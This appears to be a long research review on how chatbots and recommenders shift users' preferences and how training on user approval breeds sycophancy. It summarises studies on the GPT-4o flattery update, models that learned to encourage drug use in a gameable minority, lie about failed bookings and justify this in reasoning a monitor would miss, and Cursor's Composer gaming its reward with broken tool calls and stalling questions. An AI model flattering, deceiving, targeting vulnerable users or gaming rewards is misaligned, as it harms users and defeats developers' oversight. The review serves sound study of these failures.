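The best evidence so far on which of these rules people follow with a chatbot comes from randomised trials by Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*. They varied how relationship-seeking a chatbot was, meaning how much it joked, showed emotion, claimed personal experiences and behaved as if it cared about a bond with the user.

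The researchers varied the warmth of Llama 3.1 with a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activity as it writes. Multiplying the pattern by different numbers between −1 and 1 gave five versions of the model, from cold and formal to very warm. A prompt could also set the tone, but users can persuade a model to ignore it.

In the main trial, 2,028 UK adults signed up to chat with one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single session, then answered questions roughly a month later. The researchers also randomised the topic (personal matters or UK policy) and whether the chatbot remembered earlier conversations.

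Psychologists distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to seek it out or carry on). The trial measured both, mostly on scales from 0 to 100:

| Measure | Warm versions compared with cold ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging, first session | 11 points higher |
| How engaging, twentieth session | 4 points higher |
| How helpful | No reliable difference |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | 6 points higher on average, and the gap grew |
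| Feeling understood | 10 points higher on average, but the gap shrank |
| Intention to seek AI companionship in future | 6 points higher after four weeks |

People enjoyed the warm versions less over time and the cold ones slightly more. Hedonic adaptation would explain both trends, while mere exposure could explain only the second. Yet people who had used the warm versions were more inclined to seek such company again. Among people who had only a single session, intentions did not detectably differ a month later. A system that learned from these people's ratings would therefore have recorded fading interest in warmth, while one that learned from their return visits might have recorded growing interest.

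People's desire for the warm versions didn't seem to reflect any lasting benefit. Those versions improved people's mood a little after each conversation, but after four weeks they had no discernible effect on emotional health (0.00 standard deviations) or social health (0.04). Engagement, attachment and demand for future companionship all peaked at a warmth multiplier of 0.5, so more warmth wasn't always more attractive. The median model released in 2025 scored like a model with a multiplier of 0.28.

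The evidence on wanting is weaker than the evidence on liking. Most of it is what people said they felt or intended, and the rise in sadness came mainly in the last week, when they were about to lose the chatbot. When the researchers gave people the option to spend extra time saying goodbye to it, 44% did, but the warm versions didn't get significantly more goodbyes than the cold ones.

Kirk and colleagues report that 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which they treat as a sign of dependency. That figure is weak evidence by itself. Wanting rose in about 68% of people and liking fell in about 41%, so 28% would show both if the two trends were unrelated. The comparison between randomised groups is more informative. It suggests one extra person with this pattern for every 23 who used a warm version instead of a cold one.

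The trial randomly assigned how warm each person's chatbot was and never adjusted the warmth in response to their ratings. It therefore tests the first line of the two-line model, where outputs change people, but not the second.

### Whom people would rather talk to

Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, asked whether talking to an AI makes people prefer it. In two experiments, people chose whether to share an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger. The researchers then randomly assigned them to one or the other for a five-minute chat. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a human.

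Shi and colleagues conclude that talking to AI makes people more willing to choose it again, but most of the difference they found between the AI and human groups seems to come from the people who talked to a human. Among the 944 participants in this analysis, 68% of those assigned to AI and 62% of those assigned to a human had initially wanted AI. After the conversation, the share who wanted AI rose by about 2 points in the AI group and fell by about 17 in the human group. Five minutes of typing to a sympathetic stranger may shift people's preferences more than five minutes with a chatbot does.

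A longer study, in collaboration with OpenAI, is better evidence of a move towards AI. For 28 days, 981 people talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned them to personal topics, non-personal topics or whatever they liked. Before and after, they asked whom people would choose for discussing personal issues, and people could choose both an AI and a human:

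| Topic | Would choose AI | Would choose a human |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6% → 43.2% | 82.6% → 72.3% |
| Open-ended | 24.9% → 34.4% | 80.5% → 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2% → 19.0% | 83.1% → 81.6% |

Everyone answered the same questions, so measurement reactivity alone can't easily explain the differences between groups. The non-personal group also used ChatGPT daily but hardly changed, so mere exposure can't easily explain the differences either, and what people talked about evidently mattered.

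The table deserves less confidence because the personal group was already 11 points keener on AI than the non-personal group before the study began, a gap that chance would rarely produce with groups of this size. Only 39% of the 2,539 people who enrolled were included in the analysis, mostly because the others skipped tasks or surveys, and those who stuck with a month of personal conversations may have been unusually open to them. Shi and colleagues adjusted for each person's initial preference for AI, but this only partly solves the problem. They also measured what people said they would choose and didn't track whom they turned to.

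Personalisation seems to matter less than one might expect. In Kirk and colleagues' trial, giving the chatbot a memory had no effect on how likeable or engaging people found it. *Tailored to you* (2026), another longitudinal study, found that perceptions of an AI's competence, usefulness and closeness depended more on sustained exposure than on personalisation. The three-week study *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) suggests that contact with AI may also affect how people see each other.

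### Feeds and recommenders

Recommenders change what people consume. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed an experiment on 852,937 Spotify subscribers who had never streamed a podcast there. For two weeks, half saw podcasts picked for them from their music history, and the rest saw podcasts popular with people of their age, sex and country. The personalised picks raised podcast streams by 28.9%. Among those who listened to any podcast, variety was 11.5% lower in the personalised group.

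This needn't mean that anyone's taste changed. Nearly all the extra listening came from people who wouldn't otherwise have tried a podcast, and the effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended. A recommendation can also work by informing people. *The Economics of Recommender Systems* (Aridor, Kluver and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment on the film site MovieLens that asked people what they expected of films they hadn't seen. Recommendations changed those expectations, which helped explain what people watched. Someone who has always loved slow Westerns can choose an unfamiliar film because they learn it is one, without any change in taste.

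Effects on political opinions are smaller and harder to find. For *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (2025), Liu, Hu and colleagues built a copy of YouTube and ran four experiments with 8,883 people. In three of them, participants chose up to five videos in a session of 15 to 30 minutes. Some got recommendations balanced between the two sides of an issue, while for others three in four recommendations favoured the side of the video they had just watched. The slanted recommendations changed what people watched but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

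Half an hour may be too short to show an effect. *Evaluating for the long term* (2026), a review of evidence from industry, cites the music service Pandora, where the effects of changing the number of adverts could more than double between two months and a year. Similarly, in the slow version of the two-line model (a = 0.01, b = 0.03), the reader has made only a third of their eventual move after ten rounds, so a short experiment could easily miss it.

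Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, ran a longer trial and found an effect only when people switched to the algorithmic feed. In the summer of 2023 they paid 4,965 active American users of X to use either that feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, switching to the algorithm moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. For example, those who switched were 7.4 percentage points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, positively. Party allegiance and hostility towards the other side didn't change.

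Among people who had been using the algorithm, switching it off had no significant effect on opinions. That group was three times as large, so a lack of data is unlikely to explain the result. Gauthier and colleagues think the algorithm had led people to follow conservative activists, whose posts then kept appearing in the chronological feed. They acknowledge that the minority who had chosen a chronological feed may instead react differently from everyone else.

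If their explanation is right, a company can't test for influence by switching off personalisation for existing users and seeing whether they change back. Much of the change may have happened in the first few weeks, and it may persist through choices the users have since made for themselves. The company would have to start with new users, as in the randomised test for reactivity.

The X result also differs somewhat from the loop in the two-line model. The algorithm showed more conservative content to Democrats, Republicans and independents alike, so people were moving towards what the system promoted rather than towards a guess about their own politics. The change seemed to occur mainly among Republicans and independents.

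### When the system learns from the people it has changed

Few experiments include both halves of the loop. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports a series of experiments with 1,401 participants. AI systems amplified biases in human judgements, and people who interacted with the systems became more biased. The amplification was greater than in interactions between people. This shows that such loops can occur, but a biased judgement differs from a changed taste. Researchers can check someone's judgement of an emotion against the original, whereas a reader who has come to like 125-word items isn't making a mistake.

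*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) looks for the loop across a whole population. It uses "lock-in" differently, to mean a society becoming confident in false beliefs because people and language models keep learning from each other. In its mathematical model, this happens when people trust the AI too much. In WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, the study finds that the variety of concepts fell around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support for the hypothesis. But a new version may also attract different users or lead existing users to bring it different tasks, and either could reduce the variety even if nobody's ideas had changed.

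## Training a model on its users' approval

A wrong note about one reader's taste makes only that reader's digest worse. If the company instead uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from all its readers to train the model that produces everyone's digests, each rating slightly changes what every reader gets, including those who never give feedback.

Reinforcement learning also samples different outputs and makes the ones that scored well more likely, either directly or through a reward model, rather than estimating what each user favours. An output can earn a thumbs-up because it was what the user wanted, or because it flattered the user, hid a mistake or changed what the user wants, and the score is the same in each case. Training therefore strengthens any effect on the user that raises ratings, whereas in the two-line model the assistant's influence on the user was a side effect of a wrong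 guess.

Training on approval can turn small differences in approval into large differences in behaviour. Suppose a model can report medical studies cautiously or with unwarranted confidence, and 60% of readers approve of the cautious version and 65% of the confident one. A system that only estimated preferences would record a slight preference for the confident version. But if each round of training multiplies the odds of the confident style by exp(0.65 − 0.60), or about 1.05, a model that starts out using that style in 1% of its reports will use it in half of them after 92 rounds and in 99% after 184. Developers usually penalise a model for moving far from where it started, which stops the shift earlier, but the model still moves towards the confident style.

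Training a model on its users' approval often makes it sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with users, flatters them or confirms their beliefs when a more independent answer would serve them better.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case involved GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week at the time. On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday, April 27, OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI published a brief explanation that week, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, and a longer one on May 2, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

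OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, including whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also changed how the model used memory and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own.

Some invented numbers show how such changes can cause trouble together. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.2 lower than a frank one on the main signal and 0.5 higher on thumbs. If thumbs make up 20% of the total, flattery still loses:

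0.8 × (−0.2) + 0.2 × 0.5 = −0.06

If OpenAI made only another change that favours flattery by 0.1, flattery would also remain behind, by 0.1. With both changes, flattery comes out ahead by 0.04, and training starts to reinforce it.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, asked expert testers to talk to the model and tried it on a small number of users. The evaluations generally looked good, and the users seemed to like the new version. Some of the testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but nobody flagged sycophancy explicitly, and none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it. OpenAI gave the users' approval more weight than the testers' impressions and released the new version.

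That approval was weaker evidence than it seemed, because OpenAI had just trained the model to earn thumbs-up ratings, and the user test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings along with side-by-side preferences and usage. A model that had learned to win approval by flattery would probably do well on that test.

OpenAI states as fact that the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic, that it included the new thumbs signal and that OpenAI's checks missed the problem. Its explanation of the cause, which it calls an early assessment, is more tentative. It believes that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs signal "likely" amplified the shift because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that memory increases it broadly. In the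 shorter post, OpenAI says more bluntly that it "focused too much on short-term feedback". Neither account reports retraining the model without the thumbs signal, which would have directly tested whether that signal was to blame.

OpenAI promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user tests look good, to add sycophancy to its pre-release evaluations, and to take hands-on testing more seriously. It also planned an early testing phase for volunteers. In the shorter post, it said it would weigh long-term satisfaction heavily when collecting feedback and would let users choose among several default personalities.

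### Whether people prefer flattery

The case suggests that users reward sycophancy, but an experiment from November 2026 complicates this. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) compared four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. An "objective" version was told to put accuracy before agreement, one was told to be mildly sycophantic, another was told to be strongly sycophantic, and a baseline had no special instructions. About 200 people each discussed three policy questions with one of the versions, and about 200 others got help from one with writing emails.

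The baseline was already quite sycophantic. On a benchmark that tests whether a model agrees with views the user has stated, it agreed 71.7% of the time, compared with 54.8% for the objective version and 89.5% for the strongly sycophantic one. When a simulated user kept pressing for a wrong answer to a factual question, the differences were larger:

| Version | Accuracy under pressure | How people rated it |
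|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | Less respectful and less satisfying than every other version |
| Baseline | 59.6% | No significant difference from the sycophantic versions |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | No significant difference from the baseline |

If a company trained the objective version on these ratings, the model would probably move closer to the baseline. The ratings wouldn't clearly push it past the baseline, but they wouldn't prevent that either, because people rated a version that nearly always gave in to pressure about as highly as one that gave in much less often.

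Each study had about 50 people per version, so Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for flattery. People may also have disliked the objective version's manner more than its accuracy, since it was instructed to point out flaws in their reasoning. The quality of the final emails didn't differ significantly between versions, so users lost little in this task by getting the assistant they liked.

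### Harm aimed at the few who reward it

Before the GPT-4o update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) had tested how repeated training on users' ratings could change a model. The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to be safe. In each round, other language models played users who talked to the latest version and gave some conversations a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The researchers trained the model on those ratings, then repeated the process with the new version until ratings stopped rising.

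The experiment had four settings:

| Setting | What the simulated users rewarded | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Talking to a "therapist" | Support for something harmful they wanted to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking a trip with a tool that fails | Hearing that the booking had worked | To lie that it had, or to talk them out of the trip |
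| Advice on whether to try something harmful | Advice that led to an enjoyable experience | To leave out the risks, so that more of them tried it |
| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. It also appeared in models from another family, Gemma-2, with up to 27 billion parameters.

It seems unrealistic that every user in the therapy setting would reward encouragement to take drugs, so Williams and colleagues made most users sensible and only a few "gameable", meaning that harmful answers could win their approval. When 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to recognise them from their background and encouraged them to take drugs, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It did this even when the background didn't describe them as gullible.

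Suppose that the 2% of users who are gameable approve only of encouragement and the other 98% only of caution, and count a thumbs-up as 1 and a thumbs-down as −1. Encouraging everybody then scores 0.02 − 0.98 = −0.96 on average, and cautioning everybody scores 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96. Encouraging only the gameable users and cautioning the rest scores 1. This targeting gains only 0.04 over cautioning everybody, but nothing in the reward penalizes it. A company watching its approval rate would see it rise from 98% to 100%, and a small user test would look excellent.

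Standard tests didn't reveal much either. Training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings often left the models' scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks unchanged, even when all users were gameable. When only 2% of users were gameable, the scores were no different from the original model's.

The researchers tried two remedies. They mixed ordinary safety training into each round, but the therapy model remained harmful even when safety examples made up to 75% of the data. This training improved the model's benchmark scores, so a developer might have concluded that it had worked. They also used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training, which helped in several cases. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about bookings and began steering people away from making them, which the judge had trouble recognising as harmful. In one example, the model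 asked whether the user was sure about visiting New York in such weather.

When the researchers let a therapy model write out its reasoning before it answered, the reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. A monitor that looked only for openly malicious reasoning would have missed these cases.

### The objection that nobody real was involved

The obvious objection is that the researchers chose what the simulated users would reward, and then showed that the model learned to produce it. They concede that one setting, the advice on harmful activities, is unrealistic. A real person tempted by drugs might well give a thumbs-down to a chatbot that encouraged drug use.

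Williams and colleagues reply that their results hold even if only 2% of users behave this way. They think it plausible that a small minority would, since people like validation, rate answers before the consequences arrive and can't see everything a chatbot does. They also cite a study from the same year by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on the judgements of human annotators learned to mislead them on factual and coding questions. The models had no information about those annotators. Williams and colleagues argue that users should be easier to exploit, because a chatbot learns about each user from the conversation.

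The reply convincingly shows that a small share of users can still be many people. If 2% of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users in 2025 had been gameable and only 1% of those had used the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, 100,000 people would have been rewarding harmful answers. It is less convincing on whether their feedback would be consistent enough to affect training. The simulated users reliably rewarded the same thing, but real people in distress might approve one day and complain the next, and other reward signals could easily outweigh such a faint pattern.

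The GPT-4o update has since provided evidence from real users. OpenAI added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training and released a model that validated people's anger and impulses, which makes the general worry about training on approval more credible. The update isn't evidence that a model will target particular users, though. People in general noticed the change, which is partly why OpenAI caught it within days.

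### Retraining every few hours

The makers of Cursor, a code editor, retrain its Tab model on users' reactions almost continuously, so Cursor gives a closer view of the process. Tab predicts a programmer's next change and shows it as a suggestion, which the programmer can accept with one key. In September 2025, Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explained in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* how they trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions.

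In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, a suggestion earns on average

0.75 × p − 0.25 × (1 − p) = p − 0.25

So the model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on other factors, including the suggestion's size.

The method can estimate how to improve a model only from that model's own suggestions, so after each update the company has to release the new version and collect fresh reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours at the time. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Multiplying 0.79 by 1.28 gives 1.01, so for the same amount of typing, programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before and benefited mainly from having fewer unwanted ones to ignore.

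*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026) describes the same approach for Composer, an agent that carries out larger programming tasks. The team turns users' responses into rewards, retrains the model, runs a set of tests and can release a new version every five hours. At that pace, the 92 rounds in the medical reports example would take 19 days. In a comparison on real users, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups.

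Training also found two ways to raise the reward without doing better work:

- Composer runs commands and reads files through tool calls. The company discarded any example with an invalid call, so a failed task with a broken call in it cost nothing. Composer learned to produce broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. The company fixed this by counting them as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, and code it never wrote couldn't lower its score. It learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. The share of responses that contained edits began to fall sharply until the company noticed and changed the reward.

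Composer's clarifying questions looked worth the effort of answering, but training had reinforced them because they avoided a penalty. The same can happen with any assistant that learns when to ask. Using the arithmetic for Tab, if a question earns 0 and an edit earns p − 0.25, asking beats editing whenever p is below 25%, whether or not the user's answer would help.

Jackson and colleagues argue that gaming is a bigger risk with real users than in simulations but harder to get away with, because people trying to get work done will complain, so each attempt acts as a bug report. The argument is good for code, which programmers can run and throw away if it fails. It is weaker for the gameable users in the therapy setting, who were pleased with what they got. The company also caught the clarifying questions by monitoring how often Composer made edits, and there is no equally simple count for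 bad personal advice.

Even in expert work, what a user does with an output is an imperfect guide to its quality. *Actionable Feedback* (2026), a paper on AI-drafted clinical notes, warns against treating every correction a clinician makes as the right answer for training.

### Agreement that grows without training

A model can also become more sycophantic towards a particular user without any change to its weights. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) asked 38 American students to use a chatbot for two weeks, asking it whatever they normally would. They each sent 90 messages on average. The researchers then had five models give advice on personal conflicts, with and without material from those conversations, and used a language model to judge whether each reply suggested the user had done anything wrong.

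The increases in agreement depended on the model and on what it received:

| Model | With a memory profile of the user | Other results |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +45% | +9% with an artificial conversation |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +33% | |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | +16% | |
| Llama 4 Scout | No significant change | +25% with the user's real conversations, +15% with an artificial one |
| GPT-5.1 | No significant change | No significant change with the user's real conversations |

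For three of the five models, a short profile had a larger effect than the full conversations it summarised. This is a problem for assistants that store what they learn as notes, because a note about how to please someone may also make the model less willing to criticise them. But the artificial conversations contained nothing about the user, so some of the increase comes just from having a conversation in the model's context. GPT-5.1's results suggest that developers can avoid the problem.

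Jain and colleagues also tested whether a model's explanations of political topics leaned towards the user's own views. The explanations did so only when the model could infer those views, which one model did for 45% of the students and another for 71%.

These results support OpenAI's observation that memory can sometimes make sycophancy worse. They also make it harder to attribute a sycophantic answer to training. If a chatbot agrees with a user more after a month, the company may have retrained the model on approval, or the model may just have more notes about that user. The company could check by asking the same version of the model the same question with the notes removed.

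### The moment of rating

Systems usually ask for a rating as soon as the user has seen the output. At that point the user knows how the experience felt, but often not how things turned out.

Kewenig, Tankelevitch and colleagues (2026), in *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, found a case where how workers felt did not match the outcome. In this Microsoft Research study, 297 workers wrote two professional briefs with an AI assistant. For the first brief, about half used a version that made them specify their goal, reader and scope, then choose how to break up the task, before it wrote a draft. For the second, everyone used the ordinary version.

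| | Extra planning steps | Ordinary version |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the first brief | 0.09 points higher on a four-point scale | |
| Helpfulness of the AI | 0.34 points lower on a five-point scale | |
| Mental load, from 1 to 10 | 4.71 | 3.96 |
| Time on the first brief | 27.8 minutes | 16.4 minutes |
| Could name the first topic three days later | 64.6% | 45.6% |

A language model scored the briefs, and human raters who read a sample saw a larger advantage than its scores showed. Workers who had used the planning steps also wrote slightly better second briefs and gave the AI clearer instructions, even though they no longer had the steps. Only 159 people came back for the memory test, so that result is less certain. The researchers also hadn't registered their plan in advance.

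Training an assistant on these helpfulness ratings would probably teach it to skip the planning steps. It is less clear whether that would be a mistake. The steps added more than 11 minutes, and a worker might reasonably decide that a slightly better brief wasn't worth the extra time. But the workers gave their ratings before writing the second brief and without seeing how their first compared with other people's, so they knew how long the planning steps took but only part of their benefit.

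*Supporting Without Taking Over* (2026) studied a writing tool for gratitude letters and reflections. People who liked a larger share of the tool's prompts had a more positive experience of using it, but that share had no significant association with changes in their well-being.

### Rating with hindsight

One remedy is to let people see the consequences of an assistant's advice before they rate it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) developed this idea in *RLHS* for shopping assistants and other advisers. They point out that an immediate rating depends on what the user expects to happen, which the assistant's own words influence. Training on immediate ratings therefore rewards the assistant for raising users' expectations.

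Suppose a customer wants a television with 8K resolution, and the shop has none. A television that meets the requirement would be worth 1 to the customer, one that doesn't would be worth −1, and buying nothing is worth 0. If the assistant falsely says that a set has 8K and the customer is 90% convinced, the purchase seems to be worth

0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−1) = 0.8

The honest answer leads to no purchase and seems to be worth 0, so the lie gets the better immediate rating. Once the television arrives, the lie is worth −1 and the honest answer still 0.

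Waiting for real purchases to go wrong would be slow and unfair to customers, so the researchers simulated the purchases. A language model playing the customer chose a product, was told whether the product met the requirement, and only then compared the assistant's service with an alternative. The simulated outcome comes from the facts about the product, so the assistant can't improve it with a better sales pitch. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the simulation is inaccurate, because its errors don't depend on what the assistant tells the customer.

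During training on immediate feedback, customers' satisfaction rose while the real value of their decisions fell below zero. One model trained this way claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did. A model trained with hindsight feedback said that none of them had it.

The researchers then tested the two kinds of model on 200 real people, who had a requirement to meet and had to ask the assistant about the products. The participants gave one rating after deciding and another after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Value here is 0 for buying nothing, −1 for a product that fails the requirement, and up to 1 for the cheapest product that meets it:

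| Trained on | Immediate rating (1–5) | Rating with hindsight (1–5) | Value of the decision | Regretted the decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Hindsight feedback | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

The immediate ratings are nearly the same, so a company that relied on them would have had no reason to prefer the honest assistant and would have found the difference only by asking users again.

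This is strong evidence for waiting when a user has a clear requirement and soon finds out whether the product meets it. Advice about a career or a marriage is harder to evaluate, because the results take years to appear and have many other causes. A simulation could supply an outcome immediately, but the company would be training on a model's prediction of that outcome.

Feedback on real outcomes is also scarcer and slower to arrive. Composer gets most of its feedback within an hour of an edit, which makes a five-hour cycle possible. Jackson and colleagues expect agents to work for longer between reports, so users will give feedback less often but will be judging a finished result. An assistant that asked about last month's advice would also have to work out which of perhaps 200 answers led to the outcome.

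When a rating comes later, the system has also had more time to change the person giving it. Hindsight helps the television buyer because the buyer still wants 8K when the set arrives. But the digest reader, who at first wanted 100-word items and got used to 125, would look back on a month of 125-word items and sincerely call them the right length.

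## Which preferences to serve when they change

That reader is now content, but earlier wanted 100 words. Whether the assistant has served its user well depends on which preference we judge it by. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a case with more at stake. Alice has health problems and asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and order her fast food. Obeying either request means overriding the other. If the assistant's developer has trained it to maximise her future satisfaction, its best strategy may be to soothe her worries about her health until she eats unhealthy food without guilt.

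### Why training for satisfaction might change people

The worry about Alice rests on an argument with four premises:

1. Users score the system's outputs by what they think at the time.
2. The outputs can change what users think.
3. Some of these changes raise the scores, because the changed user is easier to please.
4. Training finds whatever raises the scores.

If all four hold, training pushes the system towards changing its users in those ways, even if nobody intended it. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) goes further, warning of "preference laundering", in which a system gradually shifts its users' preferences in commercially or politically valuable directions. Unlike the four premises, which require only a satisfaction score, this prediction assumes an owner with an agenda.

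The first premise isn't true of every system. Developers usually mix approval with other signals, such as correctness, and many train against a reward model fitted to older judgements. Mixing in other signals weakens the pull but doesn't remove it, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Relying on older judgements creates a different problem, lock-in.

The evidence for the second premise is mixed. Half an hour of slanted YouTube recommendations had no detectable effect on attitudes, while a month of personal conversations with ChatGPT seems to have made people more willing to confide in an AI. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) concede in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice. Small effects also weaken the argument because training responds to differences in score, so a change in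 taste that barely affects the score has very little influence on training.

The third premise requires only that the system can make at least one change that leaves a user easier to satisfy. The 2022 paper gives two reasons why some tastes are easier to satisfy than others. There may be more content for them, and strong tastes lead to more engagement than lukewarm ones. For example, an app can please someone who loves celebrity gossip many times a day, but it can't do that for someone who wants careful reporting on Mongolia. Changing people can still backfire, and a system might do better by serving them as they are.

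The usual objection to the fourth premise is that many systems choose each output for its immediate score, so they never accept a lower score today to make the user easier to satisfy next month. Carroll and colleagues agree that a short planning horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and makes some other influence not worth the initial loss in score. But a system with a short horizon also doesn't account for delayed harm. A recommender that looks one step ahead will serve clickbait, because the reader loses trust later. YouTube explored longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait.

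A system can also have a longer horizon than its designers realise. In 2016, YouTube chose each video by how long it predicted the user's whole session would last. The length of a session depends on later videos too, although choosing this way looks like planning one step ahead. If a company keeps retraining such a system on the data the system produces, and its predictions are accurate enough, the system converges on the same behaviour as one that plans the entire session.

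The argument therefore shows that an incentive can exist. The incentive's strength depends mostly on the second and third premises, which need measurements from real products.

### A decision process with changing rewards

The standard model of a system that acts over time is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states of the world, a set of actions, the probabilities of each action leading to each next state, and a single reward function. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward over H steps.

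Carroll and colleagues let the reward function change. Their dynamic-reward Markov decision process has five parts:

- S, the possible states of the world
- Θ, the possible "cognitive states" of the person, which include anything that affects how they evaluate things
- A, the system's possible actions
- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′, given where both are now and what the system does
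- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for every θ

A cognitive state includes moods and beliefs as well as latent preferences. Carroll and colleagues chose this broader concept because methods that learn rewards from feedback capture all of these together.

Every version of the person can score every step, including steps that another version lives through. For example, you can have a firm opinion when sober about what people should offer you when you are drunk. If one policy is best according to every version the person could become, the system should follow it. Otherwise the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and there is no best policy until somebody decides which versions' scores count.

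### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as his ordinary self or returns him to it. The two Bobs give these scores:

| | Ordinary Bob | Converted Bob |
|---|---|---|
| The system does nothing | +10 | −100 |
| The system shows conspiracy theories | −100 | +100 |

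Suppose that Bob scores each step as the person he is at that moment. The first act of influence scores −100, because ordinary Bob is still the judge, and every later one scores +100. Over H steps, influence earns −100 + 100 × (H − 1) and doing nothing earns 10 × H:

| Steps | Influence | Do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −100 | 10 |
| 2 | 0 | 20 |
| 3 | 100 | 30 |
| 10 | 800 | 100 |

Influencing the person is worthwhile from the third step onwards. Carroll and colleagues also prove a general version for cases where outcomes are certain and the person can change only once, permanently. If the changed person's long-run average score can be higher than any the original person would give, and the horizon is long enough, every optimal policy changes them.

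The totals make sense only if a point from ordinary Bob is worth the same as a point from converted Bob, and nobody knows how to check that. A defender of this scoring could say that ordinary Bob set his penalty too low, and that if he really dreads conversion, he should score the first act at −1,000. But converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and there is no obvious place to stop.

The problem can arise even when the two selves agree. Suppose a person's first self gives 5 for being left alone and 0 for influence, and their second self gives 25 and 20, so both would rather be left alone. Over ten steps, leaving them alone earns 50, while influencing them for nine steps and then stopping earns 185, only because the second self gives higher scores.

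Diana's case has the same numbers as Bob's but a different story. She is tired and scrolling on the sofa, and she doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her to work out. Once she has some energy, she is glad of the nudges and wants more of them, even for times when she will be tired again. Many people would leave Bob alone and nudge Diana. No formula that uses only the scores can do both, because the two problems are mathematically identical. The model doesn't include whatever separates them, such as the fact that the conspiracy theories are false.

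### Eight objectives

Write r(θ, t) for the score that the person in cognitive state θ gives to step t. Let θ₀ be the person at the start, θₜ the person at step t and θ_H the person at the end. The three simplest objectives add up the scores over all the steps:

- initial preferences: Σ r(θ₀, t)
- current preferences: Σ r(θₜ, t)
- final preferences: Σ r(θ_H, t)

Here is what they give for three steps with Bob, who starts out as his ordinary self:

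| | Initial | Current | Final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing throughout | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Influence throughout | −300 | 100 | 300 |

Serving users' final preferences gives the system even more freedom to change them than serving current ones does, though it is appealing because people often judge things better in hindsight. The system would convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead, because it would judge the result only by the preferences he has after the conversion.

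Carroll and colleagues compare these with five other objectives and find a case where each goes wrong:

| Whose scores count | Where it fails |
|---|---|
| The person at each moment (current) | It converts Bob if it has at least three steps |
| The person at the end (final) | It converts Bob in one step |
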